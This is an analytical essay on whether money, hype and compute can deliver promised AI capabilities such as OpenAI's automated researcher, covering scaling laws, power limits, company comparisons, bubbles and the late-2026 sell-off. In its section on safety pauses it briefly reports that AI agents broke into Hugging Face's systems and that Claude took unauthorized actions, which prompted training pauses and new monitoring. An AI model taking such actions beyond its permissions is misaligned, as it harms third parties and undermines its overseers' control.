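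Both papers are now dated. Developers often train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because small models are cheaper to run for millions of customers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the ratio of 20 is best only for minimizing training error on a fixed training budget. *Skaling* (2026) offers a revised formula that predicts the error of new models more accurately in most cases. All these formulas describe only the first stage of training, not the later practice on automatically marked tasks.

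### From lower error to new abilities

L is an average over every kind of text, so it can't show which abilities a model has. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to a hard multiplication, and the probability a model assigns to the right answer rises from 1% to 100%. The model has learned to multiply, but its average error has fallen by less than 0.000005. Another model might lower its error ten thousand times as much just by predicting names and punctuation better, and still be unable to multiply.

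An ability can also appear suddenly while the average error falls smoothly, because mistakes compound over a long task. If a model goes from getting 90% of steps right to 99%, its chance of completing 20 steps in a row rises from about 12% to 82%. Someone who looked only at finished tasks might think the model had made a leap, though they might have missed the change if they had looked only at the average error.

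The only way to find out what a model can do is to test it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. Developers can raise a model's score by preparing it for particular benchmarks, so a model with a higher ECI isn't always better.

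Even a genuine high benchmark score may not mean that a model can do a job. Epoch AI's *Publications* reports that in November 2026 Epoch tried six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. Anyone who promises an automated researcher because benchmark scores are rising is therefore still hoping that higher scores will lead to the ability to do the job.

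### What money buys slowly

Money can't buy unlimited compute immediately, because power stations and chip factories take years to build. Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated how large a training run each of four constraints would allow by the end of the decade.

| Constraint | What Epoch expected by 2030 | Largest training run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 to 45 gigawatts (GW), spread over several American sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
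| Chips | The equivalent of 20 million to 400 million H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Delays that more chips can't remove | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency matters because each training step must finish before the next can start. Adding chips lets a model process more text at each step, but beyond a certain point the extra text improves the model little.

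Epoch concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible by 2030, about 10,000 times the size of the run that produced GPT-4. If the scaling law still held at that size, the new model's reducible error would be between a fifth and a quarter of GPT-4's. At 20 tokens per parameter, the run would need about 800 trillion tokens of text, towards the low end of Epoch's range.

Epoch expected power to run short first. Its estimate started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which drew 27 megawatts (MW) during training. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take 5,000 times as much computation, but Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient, coarser number formats to double that efficiency, and training to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts (GW). A later forecast by Epoch and the Electric Power Research Institute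 put the largest runs of 2030 at 4 to 16 GW.

The industry hasn't fallen behind this schedule yet. The largest training run in Epoch's records, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To reach 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030, training compute would have to grow about threefold a year, which is slower than the roughly fivefold annual growth since 2020. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* still judged the growth feasible, but it named investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely causes of a slowdown. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, expects growth to slow late in the decade. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reported an Epoch paper's estimate that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would cost $200 billion if past trends continued.

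Shortages were already delaying construction in 2026. In February, Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) reported an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that 30–50% of the year's data-centre projects would be late. Sims's *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* reported that at least 16 GW was due to open in the United States by the end of the year, but builders had started on only about 5 GW. Since a data centre usually takes 12 to 18 months to build, much of the rest had little chance of opening on time.

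One cause is a shortage of electrical transformers, which change the voltage of a power supply. Before 2020, buyers waited 24 to 30 months for one. Zhou, citing Bloomberg, reports in *US AI expansion hit by power shortages, half planned data centers delayed* that the wait can now be five years. A rich company can pay to get its transformers sooner, but the industry as a whole can't get them faster until somebody builds more factories.

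When supply can't grow quickly, extra money mostly raises prices. Memory chips cost about five times as much as in early 2025, and storage about three times, according to an analyst quoted in TechRadar's *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 canceled or delayed*. A company that announces it will double its AI spending therefore won't necessarily get twice the hardware.

Local politics can also stop a project that has the money. After the November 2026 midterm elections, the energy analysts Orennia estimated that 191 GW of planned American capacity faced new risk (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). That is many times what the largest training run would need, and developers might never have built much of it anyway.

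Even so, Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. This could happen alongside widespread delays if the richest companies get scarce equipment first and smaller projects wait. A national count of delayed projects is weak evidence about whether one leading company can deliver a capability it promises. Whether that company's own sites have power is better evidence.

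### Money and method

Two companies can spend the same amount and get different results if one has a better method. In 2021 DeepMind trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Like other developers at the time, it relied on an earlier scaling law, which recommended putting most of any new compute into a larger model. Hoffmann and colleagues, also at DeepMind, thought this was the wrong balance between model size and training text. With the same amount of compute, they trained Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters, on more than four times as much text.

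Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly everything DeepMind tested. It scored 67.5% on a well-known set of exam questions, over seven percentage points more than Gopher, and was cheaper to run because it was smaller. According to the refitted formula, a better balance between model size and training data could have matched Gopher's error with about half the compute. DeepMind had to pay to train 400 models to find this out, but anyone who read the paper could then use the improvement for free.

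A bigger change came in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, it has an ECI score of 135.8, nearly six points above the best score in June 2024, which was 130.0. Models without this training were improving by about six points a year. Since o1-preview's release, the best score has risen by 14 points a year.

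That jump is weaker evidence than it seems. The score for o1-preview is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 132.2 to 139.3, and six weeks later a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 134.3 without long reasoning. Epoch AI also dates the acceleration in the index to April 2024, before o1-preview came out. Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek allow a cleaner comparison. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month, having made R1 by giving the same underlying model reasoning training. R1 scores 139.7, compared with 133.1 for V3. DeepSeek later put the cost of the added training at about $294,000, which is tiny by the industry's standards.

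OpenAI also tried scaling up. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, may have used about 15 times the compute of GPT-4, based on estimates in *Slowdown After 2028*. It scores 137.6, five points below the full version of the o1 reasoning model, released two months earlier. This suggests that the new method helped more than the extra scale did.

However, Epoch AI found that long reasoning made one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write 10 to 20 times as many tokens, which the company running the model has to pay for every time somebody asks a question. Some of the gain from the new method therefore comes from using more compute when the model answers questions, rather than during training.

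Estimates of how fast methods improve vary too widely for a forecast to rely on one precise rate. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch estimated that the compute needed to reach a given prediction error had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Their 95% interval ran from five to 14 months, so better methods could have had the same effect as multiplying compute by 1.8 to 5.3 each year. They attributed more of the overall progress to growth in compute than to better methods. Epoch also estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between nine and 900 a year, depending on the level, though this partly reflects cheaper chips and price cuts.

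### Meta and DeepSeek

Meta is the clearest case of a company that spent heavily without taking the lead in AI. It spent about $39 billion on buildings and equipment in 2024 and about $72 billion in 2025, though much of that served its advertising and social networks. In April 2025 it released Llama 4. Meta had entered a specially tuned version in a public ranking, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and it came second. The version people could download ranked far lower. Many developers were disappointed, and Meta postponed the largest Llama 4 model.

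ECI scores support their assessment. Llama 4 Maverick scores 133.0, almost the same as DeepSeek's V3 from just over three months earlier and nearly 12 points below Google's best model at the time. Meta then invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its head, Alexandr Wang, to run a new laboratory. A year after Llama 4, the laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, scored 152.6, six points behind the leader. Muse Spark 1.2 reached 155.2 in August 2026, when the best score was 162.5. Meta's money helped it narrow the gap, but it also changed its staff and methods, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the spending alone.

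DeepSeek reported that the final training run of V3 cost $5.6 million, which it calculated by multiplying 2.8 million hours of chip use by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. As DeepSeek's report explained, the figure left out earlier research and failed experiments. It also left out salaries and the price of the hardware. At $30,000 each, the 2,048 chips would have cost about $60 million to buy. People who compared the $5.6 million with Meta's yearly budget were comparing the cost of running chips for one training run with the cost of buying a large stock of hardware.

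Comparing compute is fairer. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND rule. Meta used about 12 times as much for Llama 3.1 405B, which came out five months before V3 and scores four points lower. So DeepSeek was much more efficient, even if the famous price was misleading.

DeepSeek's later record is mixed. An updated V4 Pro scored 155.2 in August 2026, the same as Muse Spark 1.2 and about seven points behind the leader. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, and Epoch AI found that the best downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. The true gap may be larger, because there is some evidence that developers of downloadable models prepare more aggressively for benchmarks.

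Heavy spending does not guarantee the best results. Grok 4 had the largest known training run, yet it scored slightly below a model that OpenAI had released a month earlier. Whether heavy spending is necessary depends on whether a company wants to lead or follow. Every model that set a new ECI record between March 2023 and June 2026 came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, all of which spend heavily. But success also attracts money, so this doesn't prove that the money came first. Followers can spend less because they know what is possible and often how others did it.

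### The best case for money

The best argument that money produced new capabilities starts with the growth in spending. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and training Grok 4 took roughly 1,600 times as much. Both were transformers first trained to predict text, but Grok 4 could do much that GPT-3 couldn't.

Defenders of this view can also argue that spending deserves much of the credit that seems to belong to method. Reasoning training lets a model attempt a problem many times and rewards the attempts that succeed. If the model has a 10% chance of success on each attempt, 64 attempts will almost certainly include a success. If it has a one in 10,000 chance, the probability of any success in 64 attempts is less than 1%. The method therefore needed models that were already fairly good, and those had been expensive to make.

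Cheap models also often depend on expensive ones. Microsoft's Phi-4, from December 2024, scores 131.0 against 126.2 for the original GPT-4, with perhaps a twenty-fifth of the training compute. But Microsoft trained Phi-4 largely on text that a later GPT-4 model had written, so this better method still required somebody to pay for the big model first.

This case assumes that researchers wouldn't have found cheaper routes to the same abilities if money had been short. That seems likely for the years in question, but the history of the field gives some reason for doubt. The transformer, the idea behind most of the later spending, cost very little to develop. Eight researchers introduced it in 2017, and their largest model trained for three and a half days on eight chips.

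It also assumes that higher benchmark scores reflect greater ability in general. Epoch AI warns that the recent acceleration may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check, which probably include much of what OpenAI's automated researcher would do. With more compute, OpenAI can give a model millions of practice attempts at problems with known answers, but the model will have much less to practise on if nobody can easily tell a good research question from a bad one.

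## Ask what enthusiasm does, and what its loss would do

Before a company can spend money on compute and experiments, someone has to believe in it enough to fund it. Acting on such a belief sometimes makes it true. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) explained how, using the example of a sound bank in 1932. Its customers hear a rumour that it is about to fail, and the bank fails because they rush to withdraw their savings.

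Suppose the bank owes its customers $100 million and has $10 million in cash and $95 million in loans that borrowers will repay over many years. It can pay everyone eventually. But if customers demand $25 million this week, it has to raise $15 million by selling loans quickly. At 70 cents on the dollar, it must sell more than $21 million of them. That leaves it with less than $74 million in loans against the $75 million it still owes, so it can no longer pay everyone and the rumour has become true.

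A self-fulfilling expectation is a belief that causes people to act in ways that make it true. Merton added that this happens only in human affairs. Predicting the return of Halley's comet, for example, does not change its orbit.

A bank run consists entirely of what people do, so it can happen just because people expect it. A working machine also needs a method that works, and expecting a method to work doesn't make it work, just as expectations don't affect the comet. Most technologies fall somewhere in between. Few people will buy an electric car until there are chargers, and few companies will build chargers until there are cars to use them. If enough people expect electric cars to succeed, both appear. But their confidence can improve the battery's chemistry only by leading them to pay chemists to work on it.

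An automated AI researcher is closer to the battery than to the chargers. Suppose it has a 5% chance of existing by some date if nobody invests and a 40% chance if everybody does. Investors who are 90% sure of success will invest all they can, which raises the chance to 40%. Their confidence has made success eight times as likely but is still far too high, so optimists can be right that enthusiasm helps while sceptics are right that the enthusiasts expect too much. In general, if b is the investors' confidence and p(b) is the chance of success that their spending produces, their spending justifies their confidence only if p(b) is at least b.

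Losing belief has a simpler effect. If nobody will pay, a method that would have worked goes unused.

### How a promise becomes a requirement

Sociologists who study expectations have worked out in more detail how promises affect technology. Harro van Lente and Arie Rip (1998), in *The Rise of Membrane Technology*, looked at research on thin filters. Scientists had worked on many separate uses for them until people began to speak of "membrane technology" as one promising field, which then acquired research programmes of its own. The process usually goes something like this:

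1. Someone makes a broad promise about a technology, which attracts attention and some money.
2. The money pays for staff, and suppliers and customers start to make plans that depend on success.
3. To coordinate those plans, people turn the broad promise into targets with figures and dates.
4. Rivals adopt the same targets because they are afraid of falling behind.
5. Everyone now treats the targets as requirements. Anyone who misses one has to explain why, and people revise the promise in light of the results.

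OpenAI's automated researcher has followed this path. Altman gave dates for it along with a plan for vast computing capacity, and a technological milestone is one of two conditions that would release most of Amazon's investment. A deadline with that much money attached probably changes what people in a company work on. It may also change what they are willing to count as success. OpenAI itself measured whether it had built its research intern.

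*The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (Borup et al., 2006) describes how the people doing the research are often less certain of such promises than managers and funders, who know enough to be impressed but don't see the failed experiments. So when an executive and the company's researchers disagree about when a capability will arrive, the researchers' doubts deserve particular attention.

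Professional analysts also evaluate promises. In 1995 Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, introduced the "hype cycle", a chart on which a technology rises to a peak of excitement, falls into disappointment and then slowly becomes useful. *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype*, a chapter from a book on the subject, argues that analysts can help buyers tell plausible promises from empty ones. But it also describes advisers who coach companies on how to present themselves to analysts, so a good rating may reflect the coaching. The chart can also mislead, since some technologies never recover from the disappointment.

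Most of this research studies a single technology in retrospect. It explains how promises mobilise people, but it can't measure how much less would have happened without those promises.

### Moore's law

The chip industry provides the best example of an expectation that helped to fulfil itself. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on the most economical chips had been doubling every year. He predicted that this would continue for another ten years, and in 1975 he changed the doubling period to two years. Chipmakers kept fairly close to Moore's law for decades, even though it is not a law of nature.

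Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, argues in *Knowing Machines* (1996) that trends of this kind last partly because engineers believe they will. A new chip takes years to design. If a company expects its rivals to double their component counts in that time, it has to aim for the same, because a chip with fewer components would be out of date when it went on sale. Companies that make the manufacturing equipment face a similar problem, since they must start work long before anyone orders a machine.

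Chipmakers made the expectation explicit in the 1990s by publishing joint roadmaps, which listed what the equipment would have to do in each future year. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC also helped pay for that equipment by buying shares in ASML, a Dutch company that was struggling to build machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Chips made this way reached customers around 2019, more than a decade later than the industry had once hoped.

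In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) estimated how much research it took to keep the number of transistors on a chip growing by about 35% a year. They measured the amount of research by dividing the industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers. By 2014 this amount was about 18 times what it had been in 1971, so on this measure each unit of research achieved about one-eighteenth as much. The amount of research done in 1971 would by then have produced growth of only about 2% a year.

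So the trend continued because people expected it to and kept paying more for it, but physics also had to allow it. The same companies, with the same money, had once been just as confident that processors would keep getting faster, but they couldn't keep that trend going. Smaller transistors could switch faster at a lower voltage, so engineers could raise the speed without producing more heat from the same area. In the early 2000s the voltage became hard to lower any further, because tiny transistors leak current. Intel had talked about processors running at 10 gigahertz, but in 2004 it cancelled one that was meant to reach 4.

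AI developers who compare their scaling laws to Moore's law are partly right, because both give companies a reason to order equipment early and both describe steady gains that cost more and more. However, chipmakers started with a working transistor and knew how to shrink it. AI developers have a similar method for lowering prediction error, but not for teaching a model to choose good research questions.

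### The case for bubbles

Some writers think that too much enthusiasm is better than too little. In *Boom*, Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber (2024) argue that societies usually invest too cautiously, and that a bubble overcomes this by getting many people to take the same risk at once. An engineer can then quit a safe job to build one part of a new technology, because she expects other people to build the rest. The book's examples include the atomic bomb, the Apollo moon landings, Moore's law and the extraction of oil from shale. Hobart and Huber prefer bubbles in which people bet on a different future to those in which people bet on more of the same, such as the American housing bubble of the 2000s.

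Most of these projects succeeded, which is presumably why people still write about them. A fair test would also have to count the equally exciting projects that failed. The bomb and the moon landings are odd examples of bubbles, because governments paid for them and nobody could buy shares in them.

Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf ran a better test in *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation* (2013). They studied American start-ups that first received venture capital, which is money for young and risky companies, between 1985 and 2004. They compared those funded when investors were backing many start-ups with those funded when investors were backing few. The start-ups from the busy periods were more likely to go bankrupt. But those that reached the stock market did better than their counterparts from the quiet periods. They were worth more on their first day of trading, held more patents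 and had patents that later inventors cited more often.

The pattern of more failures but better successes held even for the most experienced investors, which suggests that they were knowingly backing stranger ideas. Carelessness alone should have produced more failures without better successes. To check whether the pattern arose because busy periods had more good ideas, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used the amount of money going into buyout funds, which buy established companies. Pension funds often put money into buyouts and venture capital at the same time, for reasons unrelated to the quality of start-ups. The results still suggested that the money itself had an effect.

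This is good evidence that enthusiasm gets riskier experiments funded. It applies less well to the largest AI companies, because venture capitalists give many small companies a little money and stop when an idea fails. Changing course costs more for a company that has to spend tens of billions of dollars on one approach.

Defenders of bubbles also point to the infrastructure that bubbles leave behind. In the late 1990s telephone companies laid far more optical fibre than they could use, and internet companies later paid low prices to use it. Data-centre buildings and power lines may likewise outlast an AI bubble, but the chips go out of date within a few years.

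### Deep hype and neglected ideas

Ordinary hype ends when the product appears and people can try it. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that promises of AGI may last much longer. He uses "deep hype" for promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time, which are nearly impossible to check today. A company promising a new insulin has to describe a specific product, but nobody agrees on what AGI is, what it will be used for, when it will come or how it will make money. Belsunces Gonçalves thinks this uncertainty helps people raising money, because each investor can imagine a version worth paying for.

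One of his examples is Altman's September 2024 remark that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. If that means 2,000 to 5,000 days, the date falls between 2030 and 2038, so Altman could raise money for over a decade before anybody could show he was wrong.

Belsunces Gonçalves also says that predicted dates often shift with funding cycles and competition, but he does not compare the dates with the funding. One forecast on his own list may be a counterexample. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, and he was still giving that estimate in 2023, after several booms and disappointments. The theory describes how a promise could survive without evidence. It applies equally to feasible and infeasible promises, so it gives us no reason to conclude that AGI is impossible.

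Critics of vague promises about AI can easily become too skeptical. In *Promises and Myths of Artificial Intelligence*, Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski (2024) rightly criticized untestable promises about AI, but they also suggested that AI would probably develop incrementally, which looks too cautious after the progress of 2026.

A more practical objection is that hype for one approach takes money, chips and talented people away from others. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker (2020) argues that ideas in computing often succeed because they suit the available hardware. Neural networks benefited because they ran well on chips built for video games, and a rival approach that needs a different kind of chip may never be properly tested. In *A Narrowing of AI Research?*, Joel Klinger and colleagues (2020) looked for signs of this narrowing by analysing the topics of research papers. They found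 that the variety of topics had stopped growing in the previous few years, even as the number of papers rose sharply. Papers with authors from companies covered a narrower range than those from universities.

On the other hand, a boom can increase funding for unfashionable ideas even as their share of the total shrinks. For example, 5% of $100 billion is over ten times as much as 40% of $1 billion. LeCun and Silver could hardly have raised so much for their alternatives to today's LLMs if investors had no interest in AI. The danger is greater for less famous researchers, who have to pay boom prices for chips and compete with boom salaries when they hire. In the earlier formula, hype raises P(K) if the missing idea is close to what most researchers are already doing, and may lower it if it isn't.

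### What a share price measures

People often treat a rise in AI shares as a sign that the technology will work, and a fall as a sign that it won't. A share price depends on too many other things for this. Take a company with a single project, which will make a profit of X in T years if it succeeds. A simple estimate of its value today is

V = s × p × X / (1 + r)^T

- p is the chance that the project works.
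- s is the chance that the company can raise enough money to finish it.
- r is the yearly return that investors demand, which rises with interest rates.

Suppose that X is $100 billion, p is 20%, T is ten years and the company already has all the money it needs, so s is 1. If investors demand 8% a year, the company is worth about $9.3 billion. If they demand 10%, it is worth about $7.7 billion, a fall of 17%, although nothing has changed in the laboratory. A drop in p from 20% to just under 17% would have lowered the price by the same amount, so somebody who sees only the price can't tell whether investors demanded a higher return or p fell.

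A capability can be feasible and still make its inventor little money, because rivals copy it and compete on price.

The term s represents financing risk, which makes an AI company a little like Merton's bank. A company that spends more than it earns has to keep finding new investors. If today's investors think nobody will fund the next round, they have good reason not to fund this one, even if the technology is sound.

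Share prices can also move sharply for reasons unrelated to what AI can do. In November 2026, Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his private life, and the board then reinstated him. The shares rose 31% in a day on the news of his return and fell 6% the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia stock falls another 5% as AMD, Broadcom and Micron shares slide*.

Even a crash is weak evidence about feasibility. In *Bubbles for Fama* (2019), Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You found 40 occasions between 1926 and 2014 when an American industry's shares had at least doubled within two years and had beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of these cases, the shares fell by 40% or more within the next two years. Crashes were more likely after steeper rises. Yet average returns after such rises weren't unusually low, because many of the other industries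 kept going up.

The study measured share prices, and a technology can do well after the shares of companies that use it collapse. Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value between the end of 1999 and the autumn of 2001. Selling things over the internet was feasible all along, though many companies that tried it went bankrupt.

### The sell-off of late 2026

AI shares had such a crash in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the main index of American chip shares fell 12.25% (International Business Times, *Semiconductor Plunged in Thursday's Market Rout*, 2026). Chip shares fell by more than 10% in both October and November, their first two such months in a row since 2008 (Ehsan, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, 2026). In late November the Indian brokerage JM Financial calculated that the American chip index was 40.1% below its peak for the year and that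 South Korea's main share index was 48.5% below its own. The wider American market, as measured by the S&P 500, was down only 8.1%.

Those figures from NDTV Profit put the chip index's fall just past the 40% that Greenwood and his colleagues count as a crash. But the starting date makes a big difference. On 2 December the index was still 35.9% higher than at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026). The index also moved sharply from day to day. AskTraders' *Qualcomm Gains as Philadelphia Semiconductor Index Recovers Most of Drop* describes a rise of 14% on one day in Thanksgiving week and a fall of nearly 8% on the next.

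Professional investors had become more nervous. Bank of America's November survey covered 169 of them, who managed $461 billion. Those who held more technology stocks than their benchmark outnumbered those who held fewer by 12 percentage points, down from 37 a month earlier, the largest monthly drop since June 2006. A record 38% thought companies were investing too much, and 52% expected one of the giant cloud companies to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. CNA, which reported the survey, also said the investors' greatest fear for the markets was an AI bubble. Their answers concern spending and prices, and don't show whether the investors had changed their minds about what AI will be able to do.

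JM Financial blamed the falls on the cost of borrowing, political resistance to data centres and doubts about how companies were paying for them. Interest on ten-year American government debt had reached 5.04%, and in November's elections voters had backed restrictions on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballots. AFP's account in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, also mentions Huang's resignation and investors' worries about when profits will come. The worries about profit may include some doubt about the technology, but the other causes would have hurt share prices even if everyone had been certain AGI was coming.

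The debt is more worrying for AI developers than the share prices. *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?*, in the Hungarian business paper Világgazdaság, reports that the industry borrowed more than $500 billion in 2026. Over three months, the extra interest lenders demand for the risk of lending to CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, rose by 5.57 percentage points. That increase would add $557 million a year to the interest on $10 billion of new debt. For Oracle, a much larger company, the rise was 1.78 points.

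Some of the lending is also circular. According to JM Financial, Nvidia owns stakes worth $47.9 billion in private companies and has guaranteed up to $105 billion of OpenAI's data-centre leases. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Nvidia would both lose a customer and have to cover the rent. These arrangements help companies keep building while confidence lasts, but they also make a loss of confidence spread faster. This part of the AI industry is much more like Merton's bank than his comet, because what people expect affects what happens.

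### Has anything slowed?

Falling share prices matter for a promised capability only if they reduce what its developers can do, and by early December there was little sign that they had. The four largest American cloud companies expected to make about $730 billion of capital investments in 2026. That was nearly 80% more than the $410 billion that Tom's Hardware, citing a count by the Financial Times, reported for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft in 2025. JM Financial projected a much slower rise of 28% in 2027, to $935 billion. Even that could prove too high, as the companies were not due to announce their own plans until late January. At Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, capital spending in the third quarter already exceeded the cash that their businesses brought in.

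OpenAI found it harder to raise money, but it still could. JM Financial called its smaller and cheaper November round the first sign that outside investors were losing patience, but the company's valuation was still 47% higher than in March. The more serious question is how long the money will last. Világgazdaság reported an estimate that OpenAI would spend $45 billion more than it took in during 2026, about 80% worse than earlier forecasts. At that rate, the first $11 billion of the November round would last about three months.

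Anthropic had no such difficulty when it first sold shares to the public on 19 November, during the sell-off. It raised $81 billion, the largest such sale on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. AFP gives the sum as $91 billion. Either way, investors were still willing to pay a great deal for a company they regarded as a leader.

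Progress in capabilities had not visibly slowed either. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in the autumn. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought help from AI was a large part of the reason. Anthropic also announced two new models on 9 November, four days after the worst day for chip shares.

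But this evidence comes too early to settle the matter. The models of November 2026 ran on chips that companies had ordered long before. A data centre usually takes 12 to 18 months to build, so a project that loses its funding in December 2026 would have opened between December 2027 and June 2028. OpenAI's deadline for its automated researcher, March 2028, is in the middle of that period. If the sell-off hurts OpenAI's chances of meeting that deadline, it will probably do so by leaving the company with less computing capacity than it expected to have by then.

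### Pauses for safety

AI developers also slowed some of their work in 2026 for a different reason. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back parts of their training after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July.

| When | Company | What it held back | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (the practice on marked tasks) for two weeks, and its largest such run for longer | Its agents' attack and signs of misalignment |
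| Summer | Anthropic | Training in some practice environments | Time to add live monitoring and make the environments more secure |
| November | Anthropic | The first stage of training for its next model, until at least January | Better protection against theft, and better alignment |

*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) covers the earlier pauses at both companies. *Will Anthropic slow down?* (Heath, 2026) adds that OpenAI's new monitoring increased the compute needed to run the monitored models by about 20%. Safety measures can therefore slow a company down even after training resumes.

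These summer pauses came before the sell-off of October and November, so falling share prices can't have caused them. Concern about safety had been growing among the companies' own staff. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a letter asking the American government to help create a way to slow AI development if necessary (Fortune, 2026). Amodei (2026) then argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up.

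Anthropic's November delay is harder to interpret because it came in the middle of the sell-off. Amodei announced it on 30 November in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company needed the time to "improve the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment". The weights are the model's parameters, and anyone who stole them could run the model. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision. In the essay, he still rejects a complete halt, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable".

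A shortage of money is an unlikely explanation for Anthropic's delay in training, because the company had raised at least $81 billion eleven days earlier. A company short of money might well prefer to cite safety, and Anthropic did have something to gain financially. Only 27% of the $8.9 billion it spent on computing in the first half of 2026 went on serving paying customers, according to Világgazdaság, so a delay could save a lot. But Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, including some senior technical leaders, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. A firm that only wanted to cut costs would have had little reason to do that.

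No rule forced Anthropic to delay either. It chose to wait even though, in February, it had dropped a pledge to stop training if its models became too capable for its safety measures. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who thought such promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced that it was postponing its next model. Investors may have liked the lower costs, or they may have bought shares for an unrelated reason. Anyone who treats share prices as a measure of technical progress would have to explain the rise.

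A safety pause delays the forecast date but, unlike a missing method, gives no reason to think that the capability is infeasible, and six weeks is short compared with the time left before March 2028. Some of Amodei's other proposals could matter more. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that he wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a newly trained model to help develop a more powerful one, and that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, no more than four to six generations of models could build on one another in a year, even if training took no time at all. Extra funding could not remove that limit, which would constrain a company that hopes to have AI systems design their successors.

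An outsider can tell the two kinds of slowdown apart by what else a company does. A company that cancels leases and orders fewer chips is probably short of money or confidence. If it keeps its data centres and moves staff to safety work, its own explanation is more believable. There should be evidence of both kinds in January 2027, when the cloud companies will announce their spending plans and Anthropic will have to start its training run or extend the delay.

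## Compare earlier research programmes that had money and a promise

By March 2028 everyone will know whether OpenAI has built its automated researcher, but its investors have to judge the promise sooner. Older research programmes can help because their results are already known, and in many of them someone paid for a result before anybody could produce it. The share of those that delivered gives a base rate, a starting estimate for the next promise of the same kind.

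That estimate depends heavily on which cases go into it. Comparing AGI with the Moon landings makes success look more likely than comparing it with the search for a cure for cancer. The fairest method is to choose the cases before looking at how they ended, for instance by taking every programme that one agency began in a certain decade with a large budget and a deadline. People arguing about AI usually pick famous cases instead, though these are still useful for finding out what the researchers already had when the large spending began. Researchers who already had a small version that worked mainly needed the means to enlarge it, while the others still needed a method. Two programmes are worth comparing when they faced the same obstacle, even if their subjects have nothing in common.

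### Money without a method

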